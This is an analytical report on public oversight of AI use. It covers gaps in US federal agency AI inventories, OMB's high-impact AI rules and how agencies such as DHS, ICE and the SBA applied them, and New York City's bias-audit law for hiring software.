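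Mergers can make inventory counts misleading even where identifiers exist. In 2024 DHS combined a tool that modelled security alerts, DHS-103, with one that flagged unusual network activity, DHS-105, under the new number DHS-2403. DHS (2024) explained that it wanted to avoid flooding the inventory with closely related entries, which is reasonable, and it published the old numbers. But the merger lowered the count by one although DHS had not necessarily retired either tool.

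Agencies also disagree about what to list. Some listed R and Stata, which are general statistical tools, as AI uses, and a few listed them more than once. Two Justice Department offices each listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact.

The inventories are also hard to compare by subject. "Mission enabling" was by far the largest category in 2024. OMB changed the categories slightly in 2025, and NASA's new entries made science the largest that year. Many 2025 entries have no category, and more than half lack information on whether the agency or a contractor built the system.

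Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs gave less detail in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protected veterans from unsuitable uses. The department may still take the same precautions, as she acknowledged, but readers can no longer check whether it does.

### Uses missing from the lists

The inventories do not cover AI that the government deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting operation that President Trump launched in early 2025. Brookings lists this gap as a limitation of the data. The gap is serious because the operation's stated purpose included finding waste and fraud in federal programmes, where a mistake could make someone lose a benefit or a job.

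Sources other than the inventories point to more omissions. Three advocacy groups sued for records from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the records show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when DHS's public inventory listed 23. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had listed internally but kept off the public inventory without formal justification.

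The FBI's AI chief said in 2026 that the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, while its January inventory listed 50, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next yearly inventory. If the bureau approved most of them after January, it broke no rule, but a reader relying on the public list would have missed almost two thirds of its approved uses. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, has said that its 2025 inventory is incomplete, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

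### A complete inventory at Homeland Security

In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. In March 2024, GAO had still found gaps in the department's 2023 inventory.

The finding covers only whether the information is present, not whether the systems work. For example, Mobile Fortify is an ICE app that sends people's faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by another part of DHS. In the June 2026 update, ICE answered the form's question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry includes no results from that monitoring and no error rate. According to the entry, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

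ICE could give that answer and still complete the form, because most of OMB's questions about safeguards are multiple choice. For instance, they cover whether the agency tested the system before use, but not what the test found. The form has no field for accuracy or for how often officers acted on a wrong match. A person whom the app misidentified could therefore learn almost nothing from a complete inventory about how likely that mistake was.

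Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are harsher, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's own minimal standards of transparency. According to EconoTimes, they are concerned that the public cannot assess the risks and effects of particular systems. This is compatible with GAO's finding, since a department can answer every question without giving enough detail for such an assessment.

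### Changes that followed from the inventories

There are few documented cases of an agency changing a system after somebody used an inventory. The clearest comes from GAO's 2024 review of DHS's cybersecurity tools. The inventory listed two, one of which was not AI. GAO examined the other, which detects personal information in cyber threat reports so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. DHS had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable.

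DHS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and had carried them out by January 2025. It now tracks the tool's false detection rate, among other measures, and has written procedures for testing and monitoring the tool. Inventory managers in each part of the department must check entries with technical staff. The inventory gave GAO a system to examine, but its auditors found the faults by comparing the department's practices with GAO's own framework for managing AI, which a reader with only the public entry could not have done. GAO's account does not show whether the tool became more accurate.

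Biometric Update, a trade publication, used DHS's inventory to report that the Japanese company NEC supplied technology for Mobile Fortify. It did not report that the app changed as a result. In the ICE lawsuit, the litigants obtained other records that exposed gaps in the inventory.

The record may be short partly because few people read the lists or could act on what they found. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), a post on a security expert's blog, criticizes the lists for descriptions that are typically a single sentence and that most citizens would never come across.

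The 2025 inventory lists roughly 325 entries as retired. Agencies may have dropped some of these systems after reviewing them for the inventory, since the 2020 order required agencies to bring each AI application into line with its principles or retire it. But OMB's form has no field for the reason, so an agency would select "retired" whether it abandoned a tool because it was biased or let a software licence expire.

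## US minimum practices for high-impact AI

An agency can list an AI tool in its inventory without changing how it uses the tool. For riskier uses, the White House also requires agencies to put certain safeguards in place or stop the use. The current rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 with a deadline of 3 April 2026. It replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a similar memorandum known as M-24-10.

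### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21 applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights or privacy, access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services, health and safety, infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, face matching by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, and detection of fraud against government services. An agency can overcome this presumption for a particular tool by documenting that the tool does not meet the definition of high-impact.

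The memorandum does not define "principal basis". A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, including when a human makes the final decision. But according to a footnote, AI can play a part in a listed kind of decision without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for that decision.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, tried to make the "principal basis" test more precise. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) bases the test on what actually supplies the justification for a decision. If software summarises a job application and an official then checks the documents and reaches an independent conclusion, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials merely approve the software's output, that output is a principal basis, even though a human signed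 the decision. OPM consulted OMB about this reading, but it is not an official OMB determination.

Whether a fraud score is a principal basis for a decision can depend on which decision one looks at. If an investigator in the benefit office refuses a claim because of a bank statement, the score is not a principal basis for the refusal. However, the score may be the only reason the office opened an investigation, which can itself delay a payment for weeks.

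Sorelle Friedler, a former White House adviser, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Canada's directive comes close to that test. Such a broad test would avoid many arguments, but it would also cover many harmless search tools.

### Seven practices, with two ways out

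For each high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

1. **Test before deployment.** The tests should reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model can query it and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
2. **Write an impact assessment.** It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. It also includes an internal reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
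3. **Monitor the system.** Staff must look for adverse effects on performance and security, including possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. **Train the operators** to interpret the output of that particular system.
5. **Keep human oversight,** with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Offer human review and an appeal** to people whom a decision harms, when appropriate.
7. **Take feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

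None of these practices sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between groups, so an agency can meet all seven with a mediocre tool if an official signs to accept the risk.

An agency can keep using a high-impact AI system without following some or all of the minimum practices if the system is an exempt pilot or has a waiver. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. People must still be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must apply the practices where practicable. A waiver from the chief AI officer requires a risk assessment of the particular system. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

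### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Accounts of the change disagree. According to Brookings, the 2024 rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the Trump administration changed this to "the principal basis". Langevin (2026) writes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that both memoranda use "a principal basis". The two texts show that both definitions do use that phrase, and that the change Brookings describes is in the lists of presumed uses.

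| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision or action | The same |
| A listed use is presumed to count if the AI | would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | is "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Who may rule out a listed use | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate this | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
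| What that person needs | A documented risk assessment of the system | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |
| Pilots on real cases | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Both definitions also use the phrase "a principal basis", not "the principal basis". A decision can therefore have several, and an agency cannot escape the rule just by showing that other evidence mattered too.

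The change to the lists weakens the presumption. Under the 2024 text, the presumption applied even to a fraud score that was one of five equal considerations, because the score still significantly influenced the outcome. Only the chief AI officer could set the presumption aside. Under the 2025 text, it applies only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision, which is the point in dispute. OPM nevertheless tells agencies to treat uses in the listed categories as high-impact until they document otherwise.

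Ruling that a use falls outside the minimum practices also became easier than getting a waiver. In 2024 both routes required the chief AI officer's own decision, a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a yearly certification. The 2025 memorandum kept these steps for waivers but dropped most of them for ruling a use out. (Its closing checklist includes reporting such decisions to OMB, but the body requires this only on request.) The standard for granting waivers is worded the same in both memoranda, although Langevin argues that the new one is more permissive.

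The current memorandum drops several practices that the 2024 memorandum required for rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to test the AI for significant disparities between demographic groups, consult affected communities and tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. They also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, except when the AI was used for fraud detection. If the benefit office refused a claimant because of a fraud score, it would have had to tell them about the AI under the 2024 memorandum but not under the current one.

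### How agencies labelled their uses

In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, or 16.5% of the inventory, Brookings found. In 2025 they labelled 445 uses high-impact, or 12.3%. Part of the drop in share came from NASA, which added newly reported research entries to the inventory but has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. The lower share does not by itself show that agencies were avoiding the label.

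Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 flagged uses across the two years, so it is unclear what happened to the other 144. Of those it matched, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight other matched uses gained the label, including tools for medical diagnosis.

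Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new group, "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS alone had 46 such uses in its January 2026 inventory, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from criminal records and warrants for ICE. DHS reasoned that the tool outputs only address data, so it is not a principal basis for any significant decision. That reasoning is fair for decisions about whom to arrest, if officers rely on other evidence for those, but it is less convincing for decisions about where to go, since a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

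More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about their safeguards, according to Brookings. Agencies had begun publishing these inventories in January, before the deadline, and may have had safeguards that they failed to report. Still, the gaps are surprising because the 2024 memorandum had already required many of the practices, and its deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

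### What agencies did at the deadline

Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the main responses reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
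| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every non-compliant use; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; its one high-impact use still had no independent review |
| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
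| General Services Administration | Had terminated nothing; did not sort its uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no update |

Labor's statement is the most direct claim that the rule stopped something. Outsiders cannot check it or tell how many risky tools Labor stopped, if any, because the department's previous inventory did not give risk levels. NASA told FedScoop that its remaining use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were also unfinished.

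The Department of Energy was probably right to relabel its two uses. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office tool is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anybody's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency's relabelled tool manages records, which also sounds fairly harmless.

Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need the practice that the department had waived.

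DHS posted its June 2026 update in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. It had also made several other changes:

- ICE retired Hurricane Score, which had rated since 2019 how likely noncitizens awaiting a decision on their cases were to abscond.
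- ICE retired a tool for scoring job applicants' résumés that it had introduced only in January.
- The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress".
- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) relabelled a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and erased the safeguard answers it had already completed.
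- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but stated that an appeal process was not applicable.

The retirement of Hurricane Score is the one most likely to have mattered to the people concerned, because ICE used the tool on noncitizens living in the community while their cases were pending. The inventory doesn't include a reason for dropping it. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The résumé tool may also have had problems. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener at ICE sent untrained recruits to field offices, though it is not clear that this was the same tool.

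In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and still had not assessed the risks of some. If any of the unassessed uses are high-impact, the agency should have assessed or stopped them by April.

### Mobile Fortify

DHS accepts that Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, is high-impact. The dispute is about whether ICE had the required safeguards while agents were using it.

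ICE put the app into operation on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, DHS's inventory still listed pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". FedScoop reported that ICE had also not finished its monitoring protocols or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process, and MeriTalk reported that it was still working on operator training.

The timing helped ICE. Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency had to test and assess a new rights-impacting tool before using it, unless it had a waiver. OMB rescinded that memorandum on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies a year to document the new practices. The app went live less than seven weeks later. The new memorandum also calls for an assessment before deployment, but agencies had until April 2026 to show that they had done one or stop using the tool.

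Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* reports that ICE also relied on a shorter privacy form for the app instead of the full assessment that DHS policy expects for mobile apps that collect biometric data. According to the form itself, the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

By the June update, ICE reported having sufficient monitoring protocols. DHS posted the update so late that outsiders cannot tell whether ICE had them by 3 April or kept operating without them after that date. ICE did not itself test the matching models, which CBP runs, but it could have done so by submitting photographs of people whose identities it already knew and counting the wrong matches.

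A DHS document meanwhile laid out plans to give local police the face-recognition technology that immigration agents use, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could get access to an app that checks a person's immigration status. Training operators and hearing appeals would be much harder across that many police forces than within ICE.

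### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

At the Small Business Administration (SBA), the argument was about the "high-impact" label. GAO (2026) found that the agency had paused its use of AI in March 2025 and by April 2026 was allowing only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. According to FedScoop, SBA officials told GAO that one pilot would test AI's ability to report fraud. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot focused on loans it made to businesses during the pandemic.

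In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general published an advisory on how well the agency was following OMB's rules. The advisory concluded that the pilot "falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use" (quoted in Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Managers had told the inspector general's staff that the pilot did not meet that definition, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent.

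The memorandum's list supports the inspector general's position, since it covers both access to loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The managers could best argue that a flag only starts an inquiry and that investigators then need their own evidence. On OPM's reading, that could be a good argument about a decision to prosecute. It is weaker for a decision to investigate a particular borrower, if only the model's flag sets that borrower apart from thousands of others. The answer depends on how investigators used the flags, which the published quotations from the advisory do not describe.

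The managers could also have relied on the exemption for pilots. They would have had to admit that the use was high-impact, have the chief AI officer certify the pilot, and keep it small and short. The exemption became harder to claim in July, when SBA (2026) announced that it was formalising the pilot and deploying Palantir's software to identify and investigate fraud and help prosecute it.

The managers' view carries less weight because it did not come from a proper review. According to the inspector general, the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. It had also left the pilot out of its first inventory, published in March 2026. So the agency probably reported no high-impact uses because nobody had looked for them systematically. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better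 way of identifying such uses, but this did not commit it to relabelling the fraud tool.

### Stopping, relabelling and complying

The deadline very likely stopped or delayed a few uses. Veterans Affairs moved four of about 94 deployed high-impact uses out of deployment in the roughly ten weeks after the inventories were due in January. Ordinary turnover would account for one or two of these if the retirement rate in the 2025 inventory, about 9% of all entries, is typical of a year. The other two or three are too few to rule out chance, but the department acted just before the deadline and on uses that the deadline covered.

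Relabelling a use was certainly less work than complying. It takes one official's written explanation instead of seven practices, some of which continue for as long as the system runs. The scarcity of waivers is consistent with agencies relabelling to avoid that work, because an agency that can rule a use out has little reason to ask for a waiver. Yet most of the uses that Brookings could match kept their label, and a few gained it, so agencies did not abandon the category altogether. CBP's relabelling of its travel tool is puzzling because the agency had already filled in the answers that it then erased. It may have wanted to avoid the continuing duties, or it may have concluded that the original label was a mistake.

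Written explanations would help to distinguish agencies that are avoiding the minimum practices from those that are correcting a classification. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary and justification, as far as the law allows, each time they conclude that a listed use is not high-impact. CBP's entry has neither. A good explanation would identify the decision in which the tool is used, the other evidence officials use, and the date of the conclusion. A date shortly before the deadline, with no change in how staff use the tool, would suggest avoidance.

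Records of how officials use the output would be better still. The flag is probably not a principal basis for what happens next if investigators open every flagged file and clear many of them, but it almost certainly is if they accept 99 out of 100 flags within a minute, whatever the written procedure requires. An inspector general could also give outside reviewers a sample of the 110 excluded uses, mixed with uses that kept the label, and ask them to classify each one without knowing how the agency classified it.

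A researcher could test whether the deadline caused agencies to stop using any AI systems by comparing the January and later inventories of agencies that published both. If high-impact uses disappeared much faster than other deployed uses at the same agencies, the deadline would be the most likely reason. The comparison would have to count relabelled uses separately and exclude agencies whose entries lack stable identifiers.

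## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to audit hiring software every year, whereas Canadian and US federal agencies assess their own software. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published two drafts of its detailed rules, adopted the final version in April 2023, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

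### How the rules narrowed the law

The text of City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, this would include a résumé score that a recruiter considers alongside an interview.

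The city's rules are much narrower. They apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. If a recruiter gives the résumé score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a work sample 35% each, the software needs no audit. Raising the score's weight to 40% and lowering the other two to 30% each would make an audit necessary. Few recruiters are likely to write down such weights, so an employer can often describe the same process as one that needs an audit or one that doesn't.

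The first draft of the rules, from September 2022, was slightly broader on this point because it also covered output that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. The final rules dropped that word but broadened the technical definition. The draft had covered only models that developers had refined with cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, and the final rules removed that condition. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool.

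The law is also limited to screening for jobs and promotions, so it doesn't cover software that sets pay or picks people for dismissal. Screening starts when somebody applies for a specific position. A tool that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply therefore needs no audit, although the people it never picks lose the chance at the job just as rejected applicants do. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

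### Audit, publication and notice

Before using a covered tool, the employer must post a summary of an audit from the past year on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. It can instead link to this information on another website, such as the software vendor's. Employers do not send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

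The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them, and must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The employer doesn't have to notify applicants who live elsewhere, even if the job is in the city.

The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, overstates this provision by describing it as a right to opt out. An applicant with a disability may have a right to an accommodation under other laws, but anyone else who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

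An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and missing notices count separately. A bad audit result carries no penalty. In an example from the city's rules, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives 75% of Hispanic men a score above the median but only 25% of Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to publish those results and keep using the tool.

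### Reading an impact ratio

If a tool selects 35% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US federal guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, such as this one, as evidence of adverse impact. A practice has adverse impact if it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

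The 0.8 benchmark is only a rule of thumb. An employer whose tool falls below it can argue that the tool measures something the job requires, and an employer whose tool scores above it can still face a lawsuit. Local Law 144 does not mention the benchmark, but it requires auditors to calculate the number the benchmark uses.

A ratio of selection rates can also make a disparity look small when a tool rejects few people. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

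Many hiring tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00 because the two shares are equal. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

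The September 2022 draft compared average scores, which was worse than the median method in one respect. Adding the same number of points to every score changes the ratio of averages but doesn't affect the result under the median method. If women average 40 points and men 50, the ratio is 0.80. If a vendor adds 50 points to every score, the ratio rises to 0.90, even though the applicants' ranking stays the same.

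### Pooled data

Employers that use the same tool may share one audit based on their combined data. The table shows how combining data can hide a problem.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 0.89 |

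Employer A may post the pooled audit as long as it gave the auditor its own data. A woman who applies there will see a ratio of 0.89, which is above 0.8, although Employer A's own ratio is 0.50.

Pooling data from several employers can also produce a disparity that none of them has individually. Suppose one employer selects 10% of its 300 female and 100 male applicants, and another selects 50% of its 100 female and 300 male applicants. Each selects women and men at the same rate, but together they select 80 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men, so the women's selection rate is 0.50 times the men's.

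The city had a good reason to allow pooling, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation and a new user of a tool has no data yet. But the rules also let an employer rely on a pooled audit even though it has three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit. The combined data doesn't have to come from similar jobs, and the employer doesn't have to publish its own figures separately.

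### Small groups and unknown applicants

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio for such a small group can depend so heavily on one person that it is weak evidence about the tool. For example, one of the city's sample tables includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women among 2,571 applicants. The tool selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

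However, because the 2% threshold is a share, the auditor may exclude a group that has plenty of members, such as one that makes up 1,000 (1%) of 100,000 applicants. *Null Compliance*, the study of employers' compliance discussed below, found that the published reports omitted 20% of impact ratios under this threshold, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Applicants who do not state their sex or race leave a bigger gap. The auditor must report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios, and the city forbids employers to infer the missing data with software. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the rate would be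 95 of 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. That is the worst case, which assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8, and nobody knows how many actually are.

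### What the audit leaves out

The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, considers the central question about any screening device to be "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows, 2026, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*).

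The city's rules also don't require audits to cover age or disability. The law sets sex, race and ethnicity as a minimum, so the city could have required more. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit stopped at that minimum. According to *Null Compliance*, the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants. That software could have had perfect ratios in a New York audit, because the audit would not have had to compare applicants by age.

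### 391 employers and 18 audits

For the paper *Null Compliance*, researchers from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked for the documents that the law requires in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell students search the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed.

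They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

Eighteen out of 391 is about 5%, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish an audit. Only 267 had jobs open in the city at the time, and an unknown number of those used a covered tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the same share held for all 391, the law would cover about 45 of them, and 18 audits would mean 40% compliance. If it covered 300, compliance would be 6%. Neither figure is reliable, because the 300 is only an illustration and the 45 is based on employers that chose to reply and judged for themselves whether they were covered.

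The researchers therefore use the term "null compliance" to describe what the public can know, not what any employer has done.

The count of 18 is also uncertain, because some employers may publish audits that the law does not require. One employer argued, in a long disclaimer above its audit, that the law did not cover its tool. Another had taken down an audit before the study began, so the researchers did not count it. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit only because it stopped using the tool.

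The count of notices is probably too low. The law lets employers send them by post or email, and the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not have received one. The sample also leans towards professional work and may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants.

The study's findings on usability do not depend on the unknown total. Students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding anything. Companies put the documents in page footers, menus and FAQs, among diversity statements and privacy policies. Only 31% of the records that students thought might be audit reports were audit reports. One purpose of the law was to let applicants use audits to decide where to apply, but an ordinary applicant has little chance of doing so if trained searchers make that mistake.

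### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports they collected contained 116 audits, because many reports cover several tools or jobs. The reports covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

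The two studies give very different figures for low ratios, but one figure is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. In *Null Compliance*, nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but its own counts give 98%.) Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

Much of the gap arises because one study counted ratios and the other counted whole audits. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This estimate is rough because ratios in the same audit are not independent, but it suggests that one low ratio is weak evidence of bias, particularly if the group is small. No audit in the larger study had a low ratio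 for sex alone. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% showed a group of non-White applicants doing less than four-fifths as well as White applicants, and the rest had no clear pattern.

The quality of the audits is a more serious concern than the ratios in them. Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make clear which they used. The city allows test data if there are too few real records, but sets no standard for it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither can show how the tool treats people.

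In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the legally required date on which the employer began using the tool. In 62%, they could not tell what job the tool was for, though the law does not require that information. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most selected one. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, which explained that its method of combining data sometimes produced a different comparison group. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that shared some identical results. Pooling data across employers may explain this, but a reader cannot tell how much of an employer's own data is in its audit.

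### What auditors told researchers

The published ratios look better than what auditors say they see in their work. *Null Compliance* reports on auditor interviews from a companion study by Groves and colleagues. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths benchmark. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

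This is the best evidence that employers publish selectively, though it is second-hand. Auditors have a commercial interest in the view that tools need auditing, but admitting that clients withhold the results does not help them sell audits. The interviews are also consistent with the case of the employer that took down its audit.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues. This is partly because the law binds the employer, while the vendor usually holds the model and much of the data. Some auditors also worried that the rules would let an unscrupulous client pick favourable data.

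### The State Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The most detailed account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI. DCI sells audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

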